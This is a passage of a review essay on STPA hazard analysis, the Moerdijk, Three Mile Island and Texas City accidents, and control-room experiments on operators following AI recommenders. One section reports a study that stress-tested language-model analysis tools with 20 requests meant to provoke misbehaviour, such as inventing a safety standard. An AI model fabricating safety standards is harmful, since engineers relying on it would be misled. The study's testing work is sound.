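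Industry has responded with a standard. According to *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026), a conference talk, government bodies and large companies now require STPA from their suppliers, and SAE's J3307, released in March 2025, sets out what an analysis needs to be compliant. The standard should stop suppliers from presenting a list of component failures as an STPA, but it cannot guarantee that a compliant team will think of the seal-gas valve. The PHASE researchers suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and compare their lists. That costs more, but the disagreements would show where the plant's own people understand the process differently.

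### Language models as analysts

Software could do the work of those extra analysts cheaply. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) present free software that uses language models to fill in parts of an STPA. They tested it on analyses that engineers and researchers had made of real systems, and report a high degree of accuracy. When a tool is scored against an existing analysis, though, it can get a perfect score by repeating what people already found, and it gets no credit for finding a hazard they missed.

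Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, examined how much the choice of language model matters. Their program has a language model propose the losses, hazards and control structure. The program then creates one slot for each combination of controller, control action and UCA type, and the model must fill every slot or explain why it does not apply, so no model can carelessly skip a type.

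The team ran models from five companies on the same three systems: a car's emergency braking, a medical infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. Claude Sonnet 4 produced an average of 183 UCAs per system and GPT-4o produced 45. Since the program creates the slots automatically, most of that gap probably comes from the control structures, where one model drew more controllers and actions than another. Repeated runs of the same model differed much less. For the four models the team reran, the number of UCAs usually varied by 12% or less.

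These counts measure thoroughness, not correctness, and all five models date from 2024 or 2025. Stronger models seem to find more. The researchers had derived eight safety rules for such tools, such as logging every request to the model. When the program analysed its own design, a pair of models that included the newer Claude Opus 4.8 identified all eight, and a weaker pair identified three.

Comparing two analyses proved difficult. The program's first version matched items by their labels, so it reported total disagreement between models that had only given the same controller different names. Its replacement matches items by shared words. A further check that compares meanings matched 43 to 61 percentage points more of the losses, hazards, UCAs and constraints. Studies of human analysts have the same difficulty, and a low agreement score may partly reflect differences in wording.

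Instructions also had a large effect on safety scores. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a safety standard. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score was 1.03 without special instructions and 1.85 with 21 principles written for hazard analysis. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect. The program also checks the finished text and flags constraints that contain unmeasurable terms such as "adequate" or "timely".

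A language model still depends on the description engineers give it, including any mistake about what a signal measures. To catch such mistakes, a plant could have the model list its assumptions about each feedback signal and then send a technician to check them.

### No probabilities

STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is, which frustrates managers who have to decide what to fix first. Nuclear plants, for example, use probabilistic risk assessment to plan work on safety-related power supplies while the reactor is running, and STPA provides no numbers for that assessment.

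Leveson answers that the numbers would be misleading. In STAMP, risk depends on how well the plant's controls enforce its safety constraints, not on the frequency and severity of failures. A missing requirement has no failure rate, so before the fire nobody could have looked up the probability that the fertiliser plant's designers had forgotten to close a valve.

This is convincing for design errors but less so for equipment. A plant can estimate from its maintenance records how often a cooling valve sticks, and ignoring that figure would be wasteful. For the reactor, an engineer could use such records where they exist and rank the remaining scenarios by how much time they leave the operator. A valve stuck further closed halves that time, so that case deserves attention first unless it is much rarer. The fertiliser plant's HAZOP team divided the work in a similar way when it added a separate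 technique to examine the safeguards.

### Long lists and short checklists

STPA also produces a lot of documentation. The Idaho maintenance study used only broad categories and still produced 27 numbered requirements. Its table actually contains 28, because two different requirements share the label C-19. Another two have identical wording. Such errors are easy to correct in a short table but would be much harder to find among 183 UCAs, each with several causal scenarios, or in a full pass through Harrington's prompts.

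HAZOP also produces long lists, such as the 436 actions at the fertiliser plant. STPA has the advantage of linking each item to a hazard and a loss. A team short of time can start with the items that lead to a death and postpone those that only affect efficiency. The links also help when the plant changes, because an engineer who replaces a sensor can look up which constraints relied on it.

Joe and colleagues developed two checklists to reduce the work, one for investigating incidents and one for reviewing designs. They warn that simplifying the tools too much could make them less effective, and they planned to compare the checklists with full CAST and STPA studies.

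Both checklists have an entry on trust in information from automation and AI, but it describes only the problem of too little trust. An analyst who finds that operators trust the recommender completely could therefore move on, and their overconfidence would be found only under another heading, such as an inaccurate mental model. In a full STPA, the analyst considers both applying and rejecting the advice, and so is less likely to overlook either.

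### Causes outside the drawing

An analyst can examine only what is in the control structure. Leveson and Thomas advise leaving out whatever the organisation cannot influence, and the Idaho team accordingly left the nuclear regulator out of its maintenance study. Yet in the generator incident, the same team had found that a regulatory deadline seemed to put the project under time pressure. The plant planned to finish in one outage work that other plants had spread over two. A boundary that makes sense for assigning responsibilities can therefore exclude a cause of the accident. The analyst could have included the deadline as an outside input to the schedule, without expecting the plant to control the regulator.

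The PHASE researchers add that control and feedback arrows represent some human relationships poorly, including joint decisions and social influence. For example, an operator may accept a recommendation because a respected colleague always accepts them. No arrow in the reactor's control structure would show this influence, but an interviewer could easily learn about it.

Surprises are hardest to foresee when they come from a mistaken belief that everyone shares, including the analyst. Before the explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant, designers and operators all believed that two materials in the reactor could not react together. An STPA team that held the same belief would probably have left the reaction out of its analysis.

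Leveson responds by treating the analysis as a record of assumptions and repeatedly checking them while the plant runs. She calls the resulting measures assumption-based leading indicators, since they are meant to warn of rising risk before a leak or fire. On the reactor, one indicator could be the time since the last cooling test. The plant could also review its assumptions after every software update, which would address the PHASE researchers' concern about AI that changes after the analysis. These checks only cover assumptions that someone has written down, so a plant still needs operators who report odd behaviour and managers who look into it to catch the others.

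## Accidents in which operators lacked the true state of the process

Investigations of the accidents at Moerdijk, Three Mile Island and Texas City show that operators acted on a false picture of the process because they lacked information they needed or their instruments misled them. None of these accidents involved an AI recommender, so they provide evidence about operators and displays but not about how people treat advice.

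The most informative of these accidents happened on the evening of 3 June 2014, when a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the south of the Netherlands. A second vessel exploded about 20 seconds later, and debris landed 800 metres away. Two contractors' employees suffered bruises and second-degree burns. The Dutch Safety Board's official report, *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015), reconstructs the evening almost minute by minute. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* uses that report to explain why the operators' decisions had seemed right to them.

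### The evening at Moerdijk

The unit had two reactors filled with catalyst pellets, which the plant replaced every three or four years. To restart the unit afterwards, operators circulated liquid ethylbenzene over the new pellets, warmed the reactors to 130°C and then treated the catalyst with hydrogen. The explosion happened while operators were warming the reactors.

The pellets had to stay wet throughout. A plate in the top of each reactor mixed the liquid with nitrogen and sprayed it over the pellets. Any patch that the spray missed had no liquid to carry heat away.

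| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:15 | The panel operator, who runs the unit from the control room, starts circulating ethylbenzene |
| 20:56 | Heating begins |
| 21:00 | The flow to the second reactor becomes unstable; the operator thinks the unit is warming too slowly |
| 21:28 | The operator has more heat added |
| 21:47 | Liquid rises too high in a vessel that separates liquid from gas, and a safety device closes the gas outlet |
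| 22:06 | The operator reopens the outlet |
| 22:16 | The liquid rises again and the device closes the outlet a second time |
| 22:26 | The control system permits the operator to reopen the outlet, but the outlet stays closed |
| 22:47 | The pressure starts to climb steeply |
| 22:48:03 | The first pressure alarm sounds |
| 22:48:26 | The second reactor explodes |

Parts of the catalyst inside the reactors were dry. Nitrogen was flowing at 240 kg an hour, about half the design figure, and in the last hour the flow of liquid to the second reactor twice fell almost to zero. At about 90°C, ethylbenzene began to react with the catalyst. The liquid carried heat away from the wet pellets, but the dry ones grew hotter until another reaction began, which released gas. The outlet was closed, so the gas could not escape. In two minutes the pressure rose from about 7 bar to above the reactor's limit,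 which was at least 93 bar.

Leveson finds that none of the physical safety equipment failed before the vessels burst. The device that closed the outlet kept liquid out of the flare (the burner that disposes of waste gas), as intended, but it also trapped the gas.

### Gaps in feedback, training and procedures

The gaps in the operators' knowledge of the process fall into the same groups as those on the hypothetical reactor's four shifts, although no one at Moerdijk was taking advice from software.

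| Gap | What was missing | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Temperatures between the few sensors in each reactor | Kept heating while hot spots grew |
| Feedback | The rate at which the temperature was rising | Let the unit warm faster than they had agreed |
| Training | Experience of a restart after a catalyst change | Took unstable flows and repeated alarms as normal |
| Procedure | The design limit of 30°C an hour for heating | Chose 50°C an hour |
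| Procedure | The minimum nitrogen flow | Treated the flow as theirs to adjust |
| Procedure | Limits at which to stop the heating | Carried on after two automatic interventions |

The missing heating rate looks like the easiest gap to close. The screen showed temperatures but not how fast they were rising, and the graphs were too unsteady to judge the rate by eye. The Board later calculated that the first reactor had gone from 30°C to about 115°C in 76 minutes, or 67°C an hour. According to one passage in its report, the rise gave the operator no cause for concern, but another suggests that nobody noticed it. A better display would help an operator who had not noticed the rise, but one who had noticed and wasn't worried needed to know the limit.

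Even a perfect display might not have prevented the decision at 21:28. By the Board's calculation, the steam was already supplying enough heat to warm the ethylbenzene by 30°C an hour, the design rate. But the operator was aiming for 50°C an hour, so a reading of 35 or 40 would have confirmed his or her belief that the unit was heating too slowly. The operator could have seen the overshoot on the display later, but making the first decision well also required knowing the design rate, which was in the design documents but not in the work instructions.

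Leveson lists the added heat as an unsafe control action taken when heat was "increasing precipitously". But on the Board's timeline, the operator added it at 21:28, almost 80 minutes before the steep rise. Adding heat then was dangerous because the catalyst was not properly wet, and the screen did not show this directly.

However, pressure readings gave indirect evidence of poor wetting. The pressure difference between the top and bottom of a catalyst bed is normally 20 to 50 millibars. Across the first reactor it was negative almost all evening, and across the upper part of the second it began to climb at 20:16, well before the heating started. The Board points out that either the instruments were faulty and needed repair, or they were correct and indicated poor wetting. Either possibility was a reason to pause. This was a training gap more than a feedback gap, because the readings existed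 but the people in the control room did not recognise what they meant.

The panel operator and the production team leader were experienced in running the unit in normal production. Neither had restarted it after a catalyst change, although according to Shell's safety report only experienced operators should start up its plants. The alarms did not worry them because the plant's staff knew that earlier restarts had also been unsteady.

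The operators' training included a rule for abnormal situations: stabilise the process, slow it down, then shut it down. But during a start-up, they could let the process run outside its limits as long as no unsafe situation could arise. To use that exception safely, they had to understand fully why the process had exceeded its limits. They therefore had the most discretion during start-up, which was the phase they understood least. A fixed trigger, such as stopping the heat whenever the gas outlet closed, would not have depended on their understanding.

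The control system was set up for normal production and had no function for raising the temperature at a steady rate, so the operators reasonably thought they could do better by hand. But the flows, levels and temperatures affected one another, so correcting one could upset the others. One lesson that IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, draws from the accident is that control systems should keep a process stable during start-up as well as in steady running.

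The work instructions had lost information over the years. Operators based the 2014 version on the 2011 version, which was based on the 2007 version. They found the design book too intricate, so they did not use it. The plant had also dropped details to shorten the instructions, without assessing the risk.

The design called for 475 kg of nitrogen an hour, but after the accident Shell calculated that the spray plate needed about 1,700 kg. If the design figures had been restored, an operator following them would still have left some of the catalyst dry.

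### Why nobody reopened the gas outlet

The first time the outlet closed, the operator reopened it within 90 seconds of the control system allowing it. The second time, the explosion occurred almost 22 minutes after the control system allowed the outlet to be reopened.

Leveson attributes part of this to the control system, which she says reset itself the first time and not the second, and she recommends a close look at the software. But according to the event log in the Board's report, both times the software only permitted a reset, which the panel operator had to perform. The software therefore seems to have behaved consistently.

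Leveson lists the operator's omission separately, and her questions about it are more useful. The message about the outlet closing was one in a long series, and she could not tell from the report whether a sound accompanied it or what else the operator was doing. The Board could not explain the missing reset either.

In STPA terms, the unsafe control action is that the operator does not reopen the gas outlet while the reactors are producing gas. The causal scenario is incomplete because it does not yet explain why. The operator may have believed that the outlet was open, may have been waiting for the liquid level to settle, or may have missed the message while adjusting something else. A clear "outlet closed" indicator would help an operator who believed the outlet was open, but it might not help one who was waiting for the level to settle.

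### The belief that ethylbenzene was harmless

Most of these gaps came from the belief that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Because the operators and the process engineer thought the heating step was harmless, they set no critical limits for it.

Shell believed that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst because it had heated ethylbenzene to 130°C with the catalyst of the time in a 1977 test and seen no reaction. Shell later changed to another supplier's catalyst. In 2011 that supplier changed its manufacturing process, and the catalyst's content of hexavalent chromium compounds rose from 0.1–0.2% by weight to as much as 5%. The safety information sheet gave the new composition, but Shell Moerdijk did not notice, and its 2014 risk screening assumed that the catalyst's properties were unchanged. According to the Dutch Safety Board, a basic test would have revealed the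 reaction.

Earlier safety studies had missed it too. A 1997 review covered production and the hydrogen treatment but not the heating. A study in 2010 and 2011 was meant to find dangerous reactions, but the analysts never asked whether ethylbenzene could react with the catalyst, even though they consulted a handbook that described reactions between similar substances. Leveson reports that engineers and managers could not imagine such an explosion.

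In 2010 a reactor at a Shell plant in Nanhai, China, overheated during the same step and reached more than 685°C. The operators there suspected that ethylbenzene was the cause, but Shell's investigation attributed the event to a hydrogen leak and did not examine their suggestion. The Nanhai operators may well have had the more accurate process model, but it did not reach Moerdijk.

Moerdijk's managers also had reassuring but misleading feedback. Their main indicator of process safety was the number of large leaks, which fell from 4.9 per 100 employees in 2011 to 2.7 in 2013. Shell Moerdijk's internal review for 2013 gave the site good scores for handling changes and learning from incidents, the two areas in which the Board later found serious failings. Government inspectors mostly rated the safety management system reasonable or good.

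The Board concludes that the operators wrongly let the process continue after it had passed critical limits, while Leveson concludes that they acted appropriately, or at least understandably, given their instructions and training. These conclusions partly overlap, because the Board also says that Shell had put the operators in a position where they could not foresee the consequences of their decisions. The screen showed good reasons to stop that evening, but the operators had not been given the knowledge to recognise them. In 2019 a Dutch court fined Shell €2.5 million over the explosion and a later chemical leak (DutchNews.nl, *Shell fined €2.5m over blast and leak at Moerdijk plant*, 2019).

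### Three Mile Island and Texas City

The closest real parallel to the invented reactor's display comes from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the command to close, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours.

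The light worked as its designers intended, so testing it would not have revealed the problem. The operators also had a level reading that suggested the system held too much water. Their training had warned them strongly against overfilling it, which made the effect of the misleading light worse. They therefore cut back the emergency cooling, and the reactor's core partly melted.

In 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people. Leveson lists level sensors and alarms that did not work because the refinery had put off maintenance, a control board that did not give the operators accurate information, and inadequate procedures. The relief system was not designed for the large release of liquid that an overfilled tower could produce.

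Operators were misinformed for a different reason in each accident. The light at Three Mile Island was designed to show the command sent to the valve, so the remedy was to measure the valve's position. Texas City had instruments for measuring the level, but they were faulty and needed repair. The refinery also discouraged staff from reporting safety problems to management, which made it easier for a known fault to stay unrepaired.

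A recommender that treated the valve light as a measurement would have made the same mistake as the operators. At Texas City, software could have compared the liquid flowing into the tower with the liquid flowing out. This might have revealed that the level reading was false, but only if both flow readings were accurate.

### What accident reports cannot show

Accident reports rarely record how often other operators lacked the same information and finished a shift without harm, so they cannot show how much a particular gap in information raises the risk. The Moerdijk report is a partial exception, because the Board also examined two earlier restarts.

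| | Nanhai, 2010 | Moerdijk, 2011 | Moerdijk, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wetting before heating | Six hours | Problems with circulation | About 45 minutes |
| Heating rate | About 30°C an hour | About 35°C an hour | About 67°C an hour |
| Gas outlet | Closed, then reopened in time | No problem reported | Closed for the last 32 minutes |
| Result | Runaway reaction, no explosion | No explosion | Explosion |

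The Nanhai operators wetted the catalyst for hours and heated it slowly, yet the reaction still ran away. If ethylbenzene was the cause, as the operators suspected, correct work instructions might not have prevented a runaway at Moerdijk. Nanhai avoided an explosion partly by luck, because its pump failed and ethylbenzene stopped flowing to the reactors. The 2011 restart at Moerdijk did not end in an explosion despite wetting problems, but it used a significantly different catalyst. The three restarts differ in too many ways for a comparison to establish which gap mattered most.

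Reports are also limited by what the investigators asked. Leveson had to assume much of Shell's control structure, and she warns that her version almost certainly differs from the real one. Where the report gave no reason for a decision, she wrote down the question investigators should have asked. Several of these questions concern the design of the control-room screens, which the report barely describes. A summary from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2018) similarly notes that analysts who apply STEP, another method used on Moerdijk, to a finished report may be left with many questions about when events happened and what caused them.

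The reports also cannot show whether a recommender would have helped. At Moerdijk, fairly simple software could have calculated the heating rate and reminded the operator that the outlet was closed, since the control system already had the data for both. The reminder might have been more useful, because it would have come more than 20 minutes before the explosion.

A recommender that chose the heating rate seems less likely to have helped. The unit had been running since 1999 and restarted with new catalyst only every three or four years, so the software would have had perhaps four or five restarts to learn from. Its developers would probably also have believed that ethylbenzene was harmless. If the operators had set a target of 50°C an hour, at 21:28 it could easily have advised them to add more heat.

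## Control-room experiments on following advice and on training

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave two groups of operators the same fault on a simulated formaldehyde plant, but gave only one group a recommender. Accident investigations can't make this comparison. They report that the group with the recommender acted much sooner but scored lower when questioned about what was happening. The advice was meant to be right every time, so the experiment can't show how people handle a dangerous recommendation. Other researchers have studied aids that fail, mostly with simpler tasks or simulated operators.

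### The formaldehyde plant

The simulated plant made 10,000 kg an hour of formaldehyde solution from methanol and air. It had 80 alarms, including irrelevant ones of the kind that distract operators in real control rooms. Each participant dealt with three faults, always in this order:

1. The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed. Nitrogen stopped flowing in while the pump kept drawing methanol out, so the pressure fell. The participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
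2. The main nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch to a backup, which took two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime.
3. A temperature controller failed, and adjusting the cooling water by hand didn't help. The participant had to call a supervisor, who sent someone to the equipment, and had to keep the reactor from overheating until the repair.

The 48 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering. All of them had on-screen procedures and colour-coded alarms. One group of 25 also had the recommender's suggestions in a box on the screen, and the other 23 did not. Two of the researchers worked for Hugin Expert, whose software the team used to build part of the recommender. An independent repeat would therefore be useful, although the least flattering results come from the team's own tables.

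### How the recommender worked

The recommender's core was an influence diagram, a network of probable causes and effects that also includes the operator's choices and the cost of each outcome. The team built most of it from the plant's physical equations.

To detect a fault, the software looks for readings that rarely occur together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nitrogen control is in automatic mode 95% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 4% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 3.8% of the time. If they actually coincide only 0.5% of the time, seeing both at once is suspicious. The software measures this as:

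conflict = log(product of the separate probabilities ÷ probability of the combination) = log(0.038 ÷ 0.005) ≈ 2

Any value above zero counts as a conflict. The software then checks whether assuming a particular fault, such as a failed control valve, would make the readings consistent. If so, it reports that fault.

Next, it forecasts the following ten minutes in one-minute steps and picks the actions with the best expected result, weighing each outcome by its probability and its cost. The team put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million. The diagram works only with ranges of values, so for the first fault it recommended a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 m³/h. A second program, trained by trial and error on the simulator, proposed exactly 5.6 m³/h. The recommender shows the operator an exact figure only if it lies inside the diagram's range, and otherwise shows just the range.

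This arrangement limits the harm the trained program can do, but the range depends on the quality of the diagram and its readings. The formaldehyde recommender could detect the low nitrogen flow because an instrument measured it. The recommender for the invented reactor had only the commanded valve position, which would have matched everything else on the screen.

The developers also knew which faults the participants would face, and they built a separate model just for the third. The experiment therefore shows how people use advice about faults the developers had foreseen. Even so, the software's first diagnosis of the second fault was wrong. It attributed the low flow to the control valve, then switched to the nitrogen supply ten seconds later, when a second check showed that the flow was still low. A program that keeps testing its diagnosis against a measurement can correct itself quickly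 if the measurement is sound.

### Why the recommender saved time

Mietkiewicz and colleagues recorded when each participant first acted, for example by switching the nitrogen valve to manual, and when they made the correct adjustment. The paper gives no unit for these times, but they must be seconds, because each scenario lasted 15 to 18 minutes and the logs that Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) describe in *Experiment data* record durations in seconds. The averages below come from 21 people in each group, and the last column is the difference between the two times.

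| Fault | Group | First action | Correct adjustment | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pressure control | Without recommender | 276 s | 339 s | 63 s |
| | With recommender | 107 s | 259 s | 152 s |
| 2. Nitrogen supply | Without recommender | 267 s | 361 s | 95 s |
| | With recommender | 63 s | 155 s | 91 s |
| 3. Temperature control | Without recommender | 190 s | 788 s | 598 s |
| | With recommender | 117 s | 680 s | 563 s |

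For the first two faults, the group with the recommender took its first action about three minutes sooner, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The gain came almost entirely from this earlier start. After that, people with the recommender were no faster on the second fault and slower on the first. They may have had less reason to hurry because the pressure had not yet fallen far.

They could start early because the recommender often reported a fault before the first alarm sounded. This is an advantage when the advice is right, but it also means that they acted when the plant had shown little sign of trouble, so they had little to check the advice against. The operator who raises the feed in UCA-1 is in the same position.

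On the first fault, the standard deviation of the group's first-action times was 131 seconds, which was more than the average. Some people must therefore have acted almost at once while others waited for minutes.

On the third fault, neither difference in time was statistically significant, although both average times were better with the recommender. With 21 people in a group and such varied behaviour, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The third fault was also the hardest task, and everyone did it last in a two-hour session that included training.

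A faster response did not clearly make the plant safer. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, based their rating of "overall performance" on how quickly people cleared the alarm. They also compared what happened to the plant, from a safe recovery to a shutdown or an overheated reactor, and found nearly the same outcomes in both groups.

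### Did people understand the plant less well?

The team measured situation awareness in two ways. During each scenario, a researcher asked three questions about what the participant was seeing, why it was happening and what would happen next, and scored the answers. People with the recommender scored lower overall and on two of the three parts. After each scenario, participants rated their own awareness on ten items, and none of these ratings differed between the groups.

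Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the recommender and so learned less about the situation. It would be worrying if they also didn't notice that they understood less, because an operator who feels well informed has no reason to look further or call for help.

But the two groups answered different questions, and at different times. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), the researchers asked most participants which alarm they would check first and why, but asked people with the recommender what its suggestion was about. Most participants heard the questions at around the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes, while people with the recommender could get the first one as early as the second minute. Someone two minutes into a fault has had less time to understand it, so part of that group's lower score may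 come from how they were tested.

The same problem affects a more encouraging result from Abbas and colleagues, who found that people who accepted more of the recommender's suggestions had higher awareness scores. Anyone who has just read and accepted a suggestion will find it easier to say what it was about, so the higher scores may not be evidence against over-reliance. The team's papers are also inconsistent about the direction of the overall effect. Within the paper by Abbas and colleagues, the abstract reports increased awareness with the recommender, while the results section describes lower awareness.

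Mietkiewicz and colleagues' results give little support to another statement in their abstract, that the recommender can reduce cognitive workload. The groups did not differ in the overall workload index or in ratings of mental demand, time pressure or effort. Only frustration was lower with the recommender (p = 0.02), and that difference would not be significant after a standard correction for testing six ratings. Average heart rate was also lower, but the result was borderline and came from 31 people.

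### What happened when people had to call a supervisor

The third fault gives some evidence about escalation, although the team did not design it to compare escalation rules. The experiment had 92 participants in four groups, two of which had paper procedures. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that some participants never called the supervisor, even though the task depended on it. They do not say how many, or whether those participants were in the group whose recommender displayed the advice to call.

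The supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest, but other alarms kept sounding and every participant responded to some of them.

In STPA terms, the channel failed in both directions, since some calls never reached the supervisor and the supervisor's instruction did not have its intended effect. Anyone writing an escalation rule for a real plant would therefore have to consider whether the operator can follow the instruction. The display could help by moving alarms that the supervisor has taken responsibility for to a separate list. The participants' behaviour may also have been partly sensible, because an operator who ignores an alarm on someone else's word is relying on that person's understanding of the plant.

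The scenario did not vary how long the supervisor took to answer, and nobody had a rule for what to do without an answer, so it did not directly test the deadline in the reactor's escalation rule. It does give the deadline some indirect support, because participants were tempted to act immediately where the procedures did not give an exact waiting time. Amazu and colleagues recommend that instructions state how long to wait.

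Participants also struggled when they couldn't tell whether an action had worked. They often assumed it hadn't, abandoned the recommended steps and tried something else, which was sometimes wrong. Others tried to follow the recommender and the on-screen procedure together, thought the two conflicted and stopped using the recommender. Too little trust in good advice was therefore at least as visible as too much, and much of it came from missing feedback. If the recommender displayed "the pressure should begin to rise within two minutes", the operator could judge whether the action had worked.

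Trust ratings would not have shown who was following the advice. In the study by Abbas and colleagues, one participant relied on the procedures, ignored the recommender and failed the task, yet gave the recommender a higher trust score than a participant who had used it. The researchers think this person may have concluded that following the advice would have gone better. A plant that surveys its operators' trust in a recommender should also check the logs to see whether they follow its advice.

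Advice can also change faster than people can follow it. During the third fault, the trained program kept raising and lowering its recommended cooling temperature while participants were handling other alarms. Abbas and colleagues found that people with the recommender became less accurate in this situation and reported a heavier workload. They suggest giving full control in such situations to either the software or the operator. Giving it to the software would remove the delay in following advice, but the software would also carry out any bad advice.

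Abbas and colleagues also trained a statistical model to recognise when a participant was likely to fail, using the state of the plant, the alarms and the participant's actions on the screen. On the third fault it was 95.8% accurate. If that figure is the share of participants classified correctly, the model was wrong about one or two of them. The model was trained on data from students using one simulated plant, so it would need a new test with working operators. The team's later paper, *Managing the unexpected* (2025), uses behavioural data from the same 92 people to predict correct responses to alarms.

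A reliable warning of this kind could help operators who don't know they are in trouble, because the software could alert the supervisor for them. On the invented reactor, however, the software would probably detect nothing before UCA-1, because an operator who calmly applies routine advice does not appear to be struggling.

Amazu and colleagues also recommend withholding the system's suggestions at first, so that operators use their own judgement and ask for advice when they need it. This might well improve operators' understanding. But the clearest benefit in the experiment was that operators started sooner, and a delay would lose much of that benefit. A compromise would be to report the suspected fault immediately and show the proposed action only on request. The experiments did not test either design.

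### A simulation in which the AI makes mistakes

Venger and Dozortsev (2023), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, varied the quality of the advice but simulated both the operator and the plant. Their results show what would happen if an operator followed a fixed rule, not what people do.

In the model, a single number stands for the danger in the process. It starts at 50, and anything above 100 is a catastrophe. At each of 1,000 steps it changes at random:

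new value = 0.99 × old value + random shock

Larger shocks lead to danger faster. The AI forecasts two steps ahead and advises the operator to stop the process if it predicts a catastrophe. It also advises stopping in 30% of steps regardless of the danger.

The simulated operator has only a rough estimate of the danger. When the AI advises a stop, the operator continues if the estimate is low and stops if it is high. If it is in between, the operator takes one cautious step to learn more before deciding. A separate setting controls how much the operator trusts the AI's silence. At full trust, an operator who gets no signal never stops or checks. At zero trust, the operator is just as careful without a signal as with one.

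Venger and Dozortsev ran the model under two sets of conditions. In the easier set, the shocks were smaller, the operator's estimate was accurate and the AI never missed a threat. Full trust worked well under these conditions. The best-scoring strategy was fairly bold and led to 0.05 accidents per run, the most the researchers allowed.

In the harder set, danger came on faster, the estimate was less accurate and the AI stayed silent in 20% of steps, regardless of what was about to happen. An operator with full trust had 22 accidents in 200 runs (0.11 per run), even with the most cautious response to the signals the AI did give. When the researchers lowered the trust setting to 0.4 and changed nothing else, there were no accidents in 200 runs.

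This is the most useful comparison in the paper because only one thing differs. Being cautious about the AI's warnings could not help the operator when the AI failed to give one, so the operator also had to watch the process when there was no warning.

The safest strategy scored about 11,300 points, while a bolder one at the same level of trust scored about 16,000 but had 0.03 accidents per run. The best strategy was to take extra looks at the process often when the penalty for looking was small, and not at all when it was large. Calling a supervisor is also a way to get more information before deciding, so operators will probably call less often if their plant makes such calls slow or embarrassing.

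The model cannot show which of the harder conditions had the worst effect, because the researchers changed several of them together. They also kept the false-alarm rate at 30% throughout, so the model cannot show how a higher or lower rate would change the results.

A bigger limitation for industrial recommenders is that the AI in this model only advises the operator to stop, and stopping is always safe. Following bad advice wastes money but never causes an accident. The model covers an operator who fails to act because the AI gives no advice, but not one who follows advice to raise the feed when the cooling is too weak. On the invented reactor, even stopping the feed is dangerous if the feed stays off too long.

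### Training with an aid that fails

Researchers divide automation bias into omission errors (missing a problem that the aid did not report) and commission errors (acting on wrong advice). UCA-1 is a commission error, and failing to cut the feed because the recommender never suggested it is an omission error.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether training could reduce both. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid miss a fault. The researchers only told the others that it might fail.

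People who had experienced a miss watched more carefully for faults that the aid had not reported and made fewer omission errors. But they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more than the other group did, and they made just as many commission errors.

This suggests that practice works better than warnings, at least for omission errors. Both groups knew the aid could fail, but the group that had seen it fail behaved differently. The AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias is closer to a warning than to practice.

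The result also suggests that people learn about the particular failure they encounter. If so, a simulator session in which the recommender fails to report a fault would do little to prevent UCA-1. The reactor's training requirement calls for practice with wrong advice, which fits UCA-1 better, but this experiment did not test whether such practice reduces commission errors. With only 24 people divided between two kinds of training, the researchers could also have missed a modest effect.

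*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the field, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Training may still reduce some of the errors, as it did in the study by Bahner and colleagues, but a plant should not rely on it as the only safeguard.

The review also concludes that automation bias can affect teams. This is another reason for the reactor's rule that a supervisor's reply extends the deadline only if it contains new evidence.

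The review finds that operators become complacent when several tasks compete for their attention. Trainees who practise with wrong advice on an otherwise quiet simulator may therefore do better there than on a busy shift. Training sessions should include other alarms and tasks, as the formaldehyde experiments did.

The effect of training may also fade. A recommender may give good advice for months after the simulator session, and each success gives the operator another reason to stop checking. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether the failure was their first or second. Bad experiences had stronger effects than good ones. This suggests that occasional refresher sessions might help, although a laboratory experiment can't reproduce months of routine work.

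The choice of practice problems also matters. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people sorting shapes with an automated aid sought its help more often, and were more influenced by it, when the problems were difficult. In real systems, the aid may well be least reliable on those problems. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of advice on avoiding ship collisions, used an aid programmed to make more errors on harder problems because this pattern seemed so plausible. Sorting shapes is very different from running a reactor, but a trainer who includes wrong advice only in easy cases is probably testing operators where they need the least help.

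Control-room researchers could borrow the design of an emergency medicine study, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), in which 35 clinicians worked through 12 cases. The clinicians had no AI support in three cases, saw information from the AI in three, and saw both information and recommendations in six. Each clinician received nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones.

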